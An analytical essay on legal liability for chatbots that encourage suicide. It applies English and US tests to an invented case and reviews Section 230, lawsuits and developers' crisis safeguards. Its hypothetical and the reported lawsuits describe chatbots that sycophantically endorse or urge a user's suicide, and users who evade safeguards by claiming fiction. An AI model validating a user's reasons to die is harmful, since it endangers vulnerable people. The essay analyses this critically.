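By 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a digest of court records. We can therefore only predict how the older tests would apply to a chatbot, and the predictions are easiest to compare on a single set of facts.

### An invented case

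Owen is 24 and has depression. For four months he talks to a general-purpose chatbot most evenings, and he often mentions suicide. Each time, the chatbot gives him a helpline number. Its other replies gradually move from sympathy to agreement, until it tells him that his reasons for wanting to die are sound. On the last night he writes that he is no longer sure and might ring his sister. The chatbot repeats the helpline number and adds that his reasons still make sense and nobody could blame him. Owen rings no one and dies by suicide within the hour.

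Five variations each change one fact:

- The chatbot expresses sympathy throughout but never agrees that he should die.
- After he hesitates on the last night, it urges him to go ahead.
- Owen is 15.
- Owen is psychotic, and was so before the chats began.
- Owen says that the conversations are for a story he is writing.

The table gives predictions of whether each test could be met, assuming for now that a human adviser wrote the same replies. "Possible" means a court could reasonably decide either way.

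| Version | Voluntary-act rule | Model Penal Code homicide | Overborne will | Course of conduct | English encouragement offence | Negligence claim in California | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | If intended | Possible | The adviser approved of an adult's decision without pressing him |
| Sympathy only | No | No | No | No | No | Unlikely | Comfort is not encouragement |
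| Urged on after hesitating | Unlikely | No | Possible | Unlikely | If intended | Stronger | He was turning back when the adviser pressed him |
| Aged 15 | Possible | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | If intended | Stronger | The law doubts that a child chooses freely |
| Psychotic | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | If intended | Depends on what he disclosed | His illness may remove free choice, but it also offers another explanation for the death |
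| Presented as fiction | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Hard to prove | Weaker | The replies look less like advice to a real person |

### The basic case in the criminal courts

All the tests except the encouragement offence require proof that Owen would have lived without the replies. His last messages help show this, because he was thinking of ringing his sister and dropped the idea after the adviser wrote back. A civil jury could find that a better reply would probably have led him to ring her. A criminal jury would have to be sure that he would have lived, which is harder to prove because he was already depressed and had ignored four months of referrals.

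Under the English voluntary-act rule, the prosecution would have to show that Owen fell within one of the exceptions in *Kennedy*. Depression might make him "vulnerable", a word the House of Lords left undefined. Mistake is another exception, and Owen may have been mistaken in thinking he could never recover. But many people who die by suicide hold that belief, so accepting this argument would leave the rule with little effect in suicide cases. The court would probably want evidence that his illness had seriously impaired his judgement that night.

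Under the Model Penal Code, causing a suicide is homicide only if the adviser does it purposely and by force, duress or deception. A reckless adviser therefore cannot be guilty of homicide, however obvious the danger. A state that does not require any of those means, such as Hawaii, could convict an adviser who wanted Owen to die.

In Massachusetts, the prosecution would have to show that the adviser overcame Owen's will. Michelle Carter scolded Conrad Roy, extracted promises from him and told him to go back. Owen's adviser never asked him to do anything. *Carter* already extended the law, since Binder and Chiesa found no earlier American homicide conviction based solely on verbally encouraging a person who intentionally killed himself. A court would have to extend it again to cover approval.

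Four months of replies might look like the course of conduct that prosecutors have relied on against abusive partners. But English prosecutors would still need a separate crime, and agreeing with someone is not a crime. Owen's adviser was not violent, as Lee Milne had been, and did not repeatedly tell Owen to kill himself, as Inyoung You had told her boyfriend.

Only the English encouragement offence fits the basic case well. Telling a suicidal man that his reasons are sound could encourage him, and the prosecution does not have to prove that it did, so the verdict would depend on what the adviser intended. The same replies would probably not be enough for a conviction in California, where courts require active participation in a particular suicide, or in Minnesota, where only assistance is still a crime.

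### The basic case in a civil court

A negligence claim does not require intent, and Owen's death was plainly foreseeable to anyone who had read his messages. The hard question in California is whether his suicide is a superseding cause.

Owen's hesitation is his family's best evidence of factual cause, but it also hurts their case because it suggests that he was still weighing his options. Under *Tate*, carelessness is a legal cause of a suicide if it produced a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse. Owen was ill before he met the adviser, and since he was thinking of ringing his sister, he may still have been able to hold back.

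The family could try to avoid *Tate* in two ways. They could argue that the adviser owed Owen a special duty, as a hospital does, or ask the court to settle the question *Tate* left open, which is whether a careless defendant can be liable for a voluntary suicide that was reasonably foreseeable. No court has decided either argument for a chatbot. English law might be slightly easier for the family because it treats freedom as a matter of degree, but *Corr* would not settle the case because Thomas Corr's employer had caused his depression, whereas Owen was already depressed.

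### Changing one fact at a time

If the chatbot had only expressed sympathy, prosecutors would have almost no case. Even the Minnesota court's definition of assistance excluded comfort and moral support. The family could claim only that the chatbot should have done more, but *Nally* held that knowing someone may be suicidal does not by itself create a duty to prevent the suicide.

If the adviser urged Owen on after he hesitated, the case would be close to *Carter*. The timing would be similar, and the evidence would be better because the log would record the exact words. A prosecutor would still have to show that Owen's will was overborne, and the adviser has no romantic hold over him and makes no threat. Four months of nightly conversation might partly make up for the lack of either if Owen had come to confide in nobody else.

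The English voluntary-act rule gives less weight to urging, because it treats persuasion as a reason for an act and not as its cause. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a 2023 English criminal case that illustrates this. Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied with encouragement. The sentencing judge found that its replies were part of the reason he went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow, but Chail was still guilty of his own crime.

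If Owen were 15, *Kennedy*'s exception for the young would apply, although the Lords did not say how young a person must be. A jury would also expect more care towards a child. The lawsuit described in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) may test this. It alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. Emma's claims include one under California's SB 243. Age does not change the test for factual cause, however, so a 15-year-old's family would have to prove as much as Owen's about what would otherwise have happened.

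If psychosis kept Owen from understanding what he was doing, the voluntary-act rule might not apply to him. But the defence could also argue that the psychosis, rather than the chatbot, caused his death. Much would depend on whether his messages showed his delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a San Francisco lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he proves that the chatbot made his illness worse, he will fit *Tate*'s exception better than someone whose condition never changed.

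If Owen had presented the chats as fiction, the adviser could argue that the encouragement was dialogue for a character. That argument would be good if nothing else in the conversation pointed to Owen himself, but poor if he had spent four months describing his own depression and mentioned a story only on the last night. A court would read the whole log, as prosecutors did with Tyler Webb's messages to show that Webb could not have thought he was role-playing.

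### Whose act is the encouragement?

No human adviser wrote Owen's replies, and the law does not recognise a model as having a mind, so a court has to decide how far the replies count as the developer's conduct.

Courts seem willing to attribute what an AI system does to a person or a company. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that when a person uses an AI agent to gain access to a computer, the person is the one gaining access under the federal hacking law, not the agent. The difficult part, according to Techdirt, is working out which person. A month earlier, a judge ordered Google to defend a defamation suit over false statements its AI generated, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

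Even if a chatbot's words are attributed to the company, prosecutors must still prove the mental state that a crime requires. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, faced this problem when he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person", it would face murder charges (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He acknowledged that it is not a person and called the question of OpenAI's own guilt "uncharted territory" (FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). His decision would depend on what subpoenas revealed about the company's internal policies and training materials (Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*).

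Uthmeier's theory would not transfer easily from a mass shooting to Owen's case, because it relies on a Florida rule that anyone who aids or counsels a crime is guilty of that crime. Suicide is not a crime, so Owen committed no offence in which the developer could be an accomplice. In September 2026 Uthmeier also asked for new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). That request suggests some doubt about whether existing law is enough.

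### Corporate intention

Courts normally attribute a guilty mind to a company through someone who works for it. In England that person must usually be a senior manager. American federal courts can also attribute an ordinary employee's crime to the company, if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. Both rules require a person with the required intention, but nobody at the developer read Owen's messages or wanted him to die.

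A prosecutor might try a statistical argument instead, though an English court would probably reject it. English juries may infer that a defendant intended a result if he knew it was virtually certain. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may know that its chatbot will sooner or later encourage a user's suicide, even if the developer cannot predict whose. But the same reasoning would wrongly imply that a car maker intends its customers' deaths, because it knows that some of them will die in its cars. No English court is known to have considered the argument in a chatbot case.

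If a senior manager had approved a chatbot designed to support users' decisions to die, the manager's decision to release it could be the act of encouragement. The offence in England does not require the defendant to have a particular person in mind. No one has publicly alleged that a senior manager at OpenAI, Google or Character Technologies approved such a design.

### Recklessness and gross negligence

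Some crimes, such as involuntary manslaughter in Massachusetts, require recklessness rather than intention. A developer that ignored clear warnings might meet that standard, and developers often have such warnings from their own tests. Henderson and colleagues report that OpenAI's safety team found early versions of one model would readily answer requests for help with self-harm. In Emma's case, the complaint alleges that Google's executives knew the model they released in December 2025 was their most dangerous yet and rushed it out to catch up with competitors. If proved, this would be much stronger evidence of recklessness than a general awareness that chatbots make mistakes.

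A harder question is whether a company knows what its software has detected. Owen's chatbot offered him a helpline dozens of times, so the system had presumably classified his messages as dangerous. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent advertisements, Meta argued that only software had reviewed them. Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also hearing *Lyons v. OpenAI*, replied in March 2026 that Meta could not claim ignorance just because it had given the job to a program. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) criticises him for deciding when a machine "knows" something without properly examining the question.

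The criticism is fair, because a filter that flags a message only sorts it into a category, whereas a person reading it could understand that Owen may die tonight. But if automated flags didn't count as knowledge at all, a company would benefit from making sure that no employee ever looked. A sensible middle position would be that flags prove what the company could easily have learned, which is enough for negligence, while recklessness requires evidence that people in charge knew how often the system failed. *Bouck* doesn't settle any of this for criminal law, because it was a civil ruling on whether a claim could proceed.

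Gross negligence requires even less proof of anyone's state of mind. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company in the UK is guilty if the way its senior management organised its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The company must have owed the dead person a duty of care, which can arise from supplying goods or services. A company can also commit involuntary manslaughter in California, where the utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts in 2020 after its equipment started a wildfire.

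However, none of the people killed by the fire had chosen to die. A prosecutor who proves that a developer was grossly negligent does not need to prove intention, but must still prove causation. An English prosecutor would have to overcome *Kennedy*, and an American one would have to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the user would not have died without the chatbot's replies.

### Why negligence may succeed where the encouragement offence fails

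Prosecutors of human defendants can usually choose between the two main criminal charges depending on whether they can prove intention or causation, but with a chatbot they may be able to prove neither. An encouragement offence requires intention, though not causation, and intention is missing when a model generates the words. Manslaughter can be proved without intention, but prosecutors must show that the encouragement caused the death, and the case for causation is weak when an adult makes the final decision.

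In the version where the chatbot urges Owen on, its words are plainly capable of encouraging suicide. If a man had typed them, a jury could infer from them that he wanted Owen to die. But the same words from a model show only that its training and safeguards failed, so a developer prosecuted for encouraging suicide would probably be acquitted.

In a negligence claim, that failure is the family's main evidence. They would argue that a careful developer would have prevented the reply, and could point out that OpenAI publicly acknowledged in August 2025 that safeguards may weaken in long conversations. On causation, they would have to prove only that the reply probably made a difference. If the court did not treat suicide as a superseding cause, they could win on facts that would not support a criminal conviction.

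A product liability claim does not depend on the developer's state of mind. The family would argue that a chatbot is defectively designed if it increasingly agrees with a suicidal user over four months. In the *Garcia* order, Judge Conway let such a claim proceed to the extent that it concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Google is contesting this approach in a suit brought by a father over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" do not suit product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). That argument has some force against a claim about one bad sentence, but less against a claim about a tendency that engineers can measure and reduce across thousands of conversations.

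### Does the user's misuse break the chain?

OpenAI's misuse defence in *Raine* relies partly on its rule against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Lawler reports that the company also cited terms forbidding teenagers to use the service without a parent's consent and anyone to bypass its protective measures. A court should distinguish between these kinds of breach.

The rule against using the service for suicide is the weakest basis for a defence. It forbids what makes a user vulnerable, and someone in crisis is unlikely to check the terms of use before describing how he feels. Under the reasoning in *Reeves*, a developer with a duty to protect at-risk users should not be able to use the suicide as its excuse. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, similarly said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal. A jury has yet to hear the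 family's argument.

Evading a safeguard is more serious. A user who deliberately gets around a refusal knows that the developer did not want to provide the answer. The developer can argue that it took reasonable care, as a building owner could if a guest climbed over a sound railing. If courts held developers liable no matter how hard a user had worked to defeat their precautions, developers might make their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide with anyone, including people whom a conversation would help.

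The counterargument is that developers expect users to try to get around safeguards. Henderson and colleagues report that researchers had shown by 2023 that people could bypass safety mechanisms with simple tools, and developers now test for this before release. A safeguard that fails as soon as a user says the request is for a story may itself be defective. The users most likely to persist after a refusal also include some of those at greatest risk.

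Whether Owen's evasion could break the chain of causation also depends on which conduct the family blames, because a new intervening act must come after the defendant's conduct. If the family blames the design, the relevant conduct is the release of the chatbot. Owen's evasion came after that, so it could break the chain. If they blame the reply that urged him on, the evasion cannot break the chain because it happened before the reply, though it may explain why the chatbot produced it.

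No known ruling in a chatbot suicide case addresses either kind of misuse. Under California's ordinary rule on foreseeable misuse, Owen's passing mention of a story would probably reduce his family's damages only a little. A long and skilful effort to get around several safeguards could reduce the damages much more, and might defeat the claim if no reasonable precaution would have stopped him.

### What is settled about Section 230

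Section 230, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". If a stranger on a forum had urged Owen to die, the forum's owner would normally have this defence. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company is not protected for content it helped to create.

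Courts disagree about how much a service can do with other people's posts before it becomes a creator. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts two federal appeals courts that protected algorithms recommending users' posts with a third that did not, in *Anderson v. TikTok*. These cases are only indirectly relevant to Owen, because in each one a person made the content before the algorithm chose it.

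On 10 August 2026, in a Ninth Circuit case about Facebook and Instagram, Judge Nguyen (2026) held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early therefore usually has to wait until the case ends to appeal. The digital rights group EFF objects that the three judges ignored a 2008 ruling in which the full court said that websites must also be spared costly legal battles. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the decision left the scope of Section 230 open. The decision applies to federal cases such as *Lyons*, while most of the claims against OpenAI are in California's state courts.

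### What is unsettled about Section 230

No appeals court is known to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot generates. OpenAI has pleaded Section 230 as a defence in *Raine*, and no judge has ruled on it there. The Daily Journal nonetheless states flatly that the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases. Courts will probably come to that view.

The argument against Section 230 protection is that no third party wrote the sentence telling Owen that his reasons made sense. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect AI output. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing, though a judge's remark at a hearing is not a ruling.

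A developer could answer that its model only reworks what other people provide, including the training text and Owen's own thought of suicide. A lawyer told Fortune (2025) that some courts have protected companies whose algorithms were "content neutral", and that he expected judges to extend Section 230 as far as they could. Congress has not resolved the matter, because Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have denied AI companies the Section 230 defence.

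*Bouck* is the most useful decision so far. Fraudsters entered their messages into Meta's advertising tool, which used AI to produce new text and images. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the fraudsters, but held that the language was still Meta's creation. A sycophantic reply is similar, since the user supplies the idea and the model writes new text supporting it. On this reasoning, Owen's developer would probably lose the defence for the chatbot's own sentences, but might keep it where the chatbot merely quoted a forum post from a web search. *Bouck* is a trial judge's ruling on the pleadings, so other courts can disagree.

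Defeating a Section 230 defense can also create a problem. Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026 because the claim that Meta had helped write the advertisements made the case about false statements in a sale of securities, and federal law did not allow the plaintiffs to bring such a case in that form. Owen's family faces a similar risk under the First Amendment. To get past Section 230, they must show that the replies are the developer's own content, but the developer can then argue that this content is protected speech. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that current doctrine does protect AI-generated content despite the harm it causes. The family's best reply would be to keep the claim focused on the chatbot's design and argue that it should not have grown more agreeable the longer a suicidal man talked to it.

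## How a model should respond to a user who keeps returning to suicide

When Owen, the hypothetical user with depression, wrote that he might ring his sister, his chatbot could have urged him to do it at once and helped him plan what to say. Nothing in the law discourages that reply. No court is known to have decided how a careful developer's chatbot should respond to a user who keeps returning to suicide, but the facts that mattered most in cases about one person's role in another's suicide also show which moments in a long conversation need the most care.

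### Design choices that follow from the cases

A suicide is easier to foresee when the person is known to be vulnerable, but a chatbot that starts every session afresh has no record of earlier warning signs. If a man describes a suicide plan on Monday and asks an ordinary-looking question related to it on Tuesday, the chatbot may simply answer. OpenAI announced a partial remedy in May 2026. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39 per cent. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A wrong note could make ChatGPT treat a user as suicidal because of a remark about a friend.

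A chatbot should change its reply when a user keeps returning to suicide. If the user has ignored a helpline number ten times, repeating it is unlikely to help, and a jury may ask why the chatbot tried nothing else. The chatbot could ask what put the user off calling, suggest texting instead, or offer to help write a message to a doctor. It could also help with a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* links to a free version, run by the nonprofit Koko, that takes about five minutes. Anthropic advises users to make the plan when they feel steadier. Someone who talks to a chatbot most evenings will feel steadier on some of them, and the chatbot could raise the plan then.

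A chatbot should never agree to keep suicidal thoughts secret or suggest that it understands the user better than their family does, because isolation removes the people who might interrupt a suicide. It should also tell users truthfully who may learn what they disclose. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment from the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes a clear failure. A tester using a 13-year-old's account described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell nobody. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult, but also replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory. On another account, it said that it would not contact the user's parents, although parental alerts were on.

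A model can reject secrecy without sending every child to a parent. One teenager the testers invented lived with an abusive father, and a good reply would help her find a different adult to confide in.

The most important moment is when the user hesitates. Judge Moniz convicted Michelle Carter because of what she said after Conrad Roy had turned back. A chatbot should therefore support any doubt about dying, however faint, and help the user act on it immediately. It can acknowledge that someone is in terrible pain without agreeing that death is a reasonable answer. It should not give arguments for dying for the sake of balance, as it might give both sides of an ordinary decision. Owen's chatbot gave him a helpline number and approved of his reasons in the same message, and the approval may well have cancelled the effect of the referral.

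### Refusing, referring and continuing to talk

No known study has compared ways of answering persistent users by counting later suicides, so the evidence for each is indirect.

A chatbot's refusal to explain a suicide method is easy to justify. In a UK poll cited by Peart and colleagues, 11 per cent of people who used chatbots for their mental health said they had received harmful information about suicide. It is much harder to justify refusing to discuss suicide at all. In the same poll, 24 per cent said they had turned to a chatbot because of long waits for care, and 24 per cent because they were uncomfortable talking to friends or family. People may also be franker with a machine. In one experiment, participants who believed a computer was interviewing them reported less fear of disclosing things than those who believed a person was. If a chatbot then refuses to discuss suicide, the user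 may conclude that nobody will listen to them.

A referral connects the user with someone trained to help. Anthropic's help page, written with the helpline directory ThroughLine, says studies consistently find that crisis counselling reduces distress, though it cites none. But users who see referrals constantly may stop reading them. When the Youth AI Safety Institute gave ChatGPT 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that the institute's psychiatrists thought needed no crisis resource, 27 of the replies included one. An anonymous Techdirt commenter with past suicide attempts called automatic hotline messages "incredibly counterproductive" because they shut conversation down. One comment cannot establish how most people react, but it explains why a chatbot that gives a referral should also show that it has taken in what the person wrote.

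A model that continues to talk within limits listens and encourages the user to contact other people, but refuses to give dangerous information and never endorses suicide. Anthropic adopted this approach in its published protocol, reasoning that reducing isolation and helping people feel heard are critical to stabilising a crisis. The main danger is that safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots' follow-up questions encouraged teenagers to keep chatting when they needed to talk to a person.

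Some questions are necessary, however. "Are you safe right now?" can reveal that someone needs an ambulance, whereas "What else is on your mind tonight?" only keeps them typing. A developer that removes all questions to discourage dependence will also remove the ones that check whether the user is in danger.

The approach also depends on whether a model can recover after earlier replies have gone wrong. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by having its models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that older models had begun. Changing direction is difficult because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. In a similar test for sycophancy, the three newest models corrected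 course in only 10 to 37 per cent of conversations. Anthropic had not selected those conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Still, the company saw a trade-off between warmth and pushing back, and an at-risk user who keeps returning needs both. Anthropic has since replaced all these models.

### Ending the chat or bringing in another person

The Raine family asked the court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when suicide comes up, according to Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025). Ending the chat prevents further harmful replies, which helps if the chatbot's replies have already become dangerous. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* commits its chatbot, Pi, to interrupting conversations that could encourage suicide. But a user cut off in a crisis may feel rejected again, and the chat might end just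 as they begin to have doubts about suicide. They could also turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. It would usually be better to stop the dangerous line of conversation, such as a role play about dying, and keep a path to human help open.

Claude can end a conversation by itself, but ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* reports that Anthropic introduced the feature to protect the model in rare, distressing exchanges. Anthropic did not intend it as a response to suicidal users.

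Passing the conversation to a trained person would give the user both immediate help and human judgement, but it requires enough staff to answer. A chatbot must never promise a handover that will not happen. Joshua Enneking's mother alleges that ChatGPT did this.

Alerting a friend or relative allows someone to check on the user in person, which a chatbot can't do. It also carries the greatest risk of harm if the chatbot has misread the situation or that person is part of the problem.

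### What developers do in late 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users nominate one other adult to receive alerts. The contact must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then examine the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message includes no part of the conversation.

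OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) describes a separate teenage version of ChatGPT, which automatically applies stronger protections to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about high-risk conversations, but cannot read the chats (TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*). OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* says that ChatGPT defaults to the teenage version when a user's age is in doubt, and that the company may involve the police in rare cases of acute distress. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie (The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*).

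Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18 or over. If someone says they are younger, its software flags the account for review, and the company disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A separate classifier, a small model that scans conversations, displays a banner with crisis services when it detects suicidal thoughts. The banner then does not reappear for about two hours, although Claude can still mention a helpline. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines or to Koko.

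When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it acknowledged that the model's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Changes to the app's system prompt largely fixed this. Such changes protect the app's users quickly, but other businesses that build products on the model write their own instructions, so their users may not be protected.

Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. The organisation still recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support, because it often fails to judge when to inform, listen or refer.

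*OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (Axios, 2025) reports that Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025. According to Verfassungsblog, by October it had also improved its risk detection, and it notified users after an hour of use and reminded them that its characters were not real people. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This is a stronger measure than any alert, but its effectiveness depends on the company's age checks.

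A study by Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford researchers found that ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. Partnership on AI (2026), a group that develops shared guidance for the industry, wants common standards because companies detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways.

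### How the teenage version of ChatGPT performed

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same mental health prompts before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on 13-year-olds' accounts.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
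| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |

On prompts specifically about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses naming a hotline fell from 88 to 77 per cent. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and the increase in referrals to trusted adults is an improvement for isolated teenagers. ChatGPT also asked fewer questions, which is more worrying. It often failed to ask whether a teenager was safe, yet still offered to keep chatting. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new teenage settings may not explain all the differences.

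The parental alerts did poorly in testing. Testers created more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on them for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In longer tests after the launch, one account produced two alerts over 450 prompts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). That ratio overstates the problem, because a parent doesn't need an alert for every message, and both alerts arrived within an hour of the testing on those subjects.

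The missing alerts on the new accounts are the stronger evidence. OpenAI replied that alerts can begin only about three hours after a request to link two accounts, because it has to confirm the parent's identity. But some of the testers' accounts had passed that limit and still produced no alerts. The testers concluded that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a single one is. This is plausible, but the accounts without alerts were also on the free service, while at least one that produced alerts was paid, so history was not the only difference.

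Age prediction also failed in the test. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts on middle school, puberty and similar subjects. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched to the teenage version. OpenAI's software also uses how long an account has existed, so it might have needed more than a week, but it should not have to infer much when a user states their age.

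The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute receives money from the technology industry, including some of the companies it evaluates, though the institute says it keeps full editorial control.

### Why most alerts could be wrong

Suppose that 0.15 per cent of users are at risk, in line with the 2025 estimate by OpenAI, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, the results would be:

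- At-risk users: 1,500, of whom the detector flags 1,350 and misses 150.
- Other users: 998,500, of whom it wrongly flags 9,985.
- Share of flagged users who are at risk: 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) = 11.9 per cent.

About seven of every eight flags would be wrong, even though the detector classifies nearly everyone correctly. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to avoid flagging about 99.86 per cent of the users who are not at risk.

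This accuracy is good enough for a banner that a user can close in a second, but not for contacting someone's mother or the police. A developer therefore needs a much higher threshold for alerts than for referrals, or a person to check each alert. If reviewers confirmed 90 per cent of the real cases and rejected 95 per cent of the false ones, about 71 per cent of the remaining alerts would be right. But the two stages together would miss 19 per cent of at-risk users, and reviewers would have read private messages from nearly 10,000 people who were in no danger.

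Human reviewers may be less accurate than that. When clinicians judged chatbot replies for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Judging whether a user is in danger is a different task, but it is probably at least as hard.

Checking every flag would also take more than 23,000 full-time reviewers, at five minutes per flag. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so this detector would produce over 11 million flags a week. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact reviewers as a small team, which could keep up only if the automatic threshold is stricter or if the team reviews only users who have chosen a contact.

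The same detector's flags are much more likely to be correct for a user who keeps returning to suicide. If one in five people with such a history were at risk on a given night, about 96 per cent of its flags in that group would be correct. This is a good statistical reason to carry warning signs across sessions, and it might also explain why ChatGPT's alerts seemed to depend on an account's history. But an explicit plan to die is strong evidence even in a first conversation, and a detector that requires a pattern will miss it.

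Very few at-risk users die in any given week, so even a correct flag does not mean that the person is about to die. An alert should be worded as a request for the contact to check in, not as an emergency, unless the user has described an imminent attempt.

### Whether it is safer not to look

Detecting a user's mentions of suicide creates records that can help a family in court. The Raines cite OpenAI's own logs, which allegedly recorded 213 mentions of suicide in Adam's conversations. A company worried about liability might conclude that it would be safer not to detect these mentions.

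Failing to check for at-risk users would probably be a mistake in a negligence case, because the question is what a reasonable developer would have known. OpenAI has published an estimate that implies more than a million at-risk users a week, so it cannot plausibly claim it had no reason to check. California and New York also require companion chatbots to have a suicide protocol, which is hard to operate without some way to detect users at risk.

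Knowledge of a particular user matters more in other parts of the law, where it can turn carelessness into recklessness. It might also support a duty to warn like the therapist's in *Tarasoff*, although *Nally* points the other way. No court is known to have decided which approach applies to a company whose software has flagged a user. A company would be in the weakest position if it detected a danger and did nothing. According to the Raines, ChatGPT detected hundreds of warning signs and alerted nobody, which Verfassungsblog calls "intolerable".

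Advertising alerts can also create legal risk for a developer, because American law can hold someone liable for carrying out a protective task carelessly if other people relied on it. A father who trusts ChatGPT to warn him may stop checking his daughter's phone, and if no alert comes, his reliance could help to prove causation. The Youth AI Safety Institute fears that ChatGPT for Teens gives parents false confidence, which would be a legal problem for OpenAI as well as a safety problem. The company has since updated a help page to explain the delay in linking accounts.

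Legislators could reduce developers' incentive to avoid detecting suicidal users by protecting those that make reasonable efforts to detect them and act on what they find, while leaving developers liable if their chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm. American courts already tend not to allow safety improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness, so that defendants are not afraid to make them. A similar rule excluding a system's flags of suicidal messages would be harder to justify, because the flags may be the only evidence of what the company could have known before the death.

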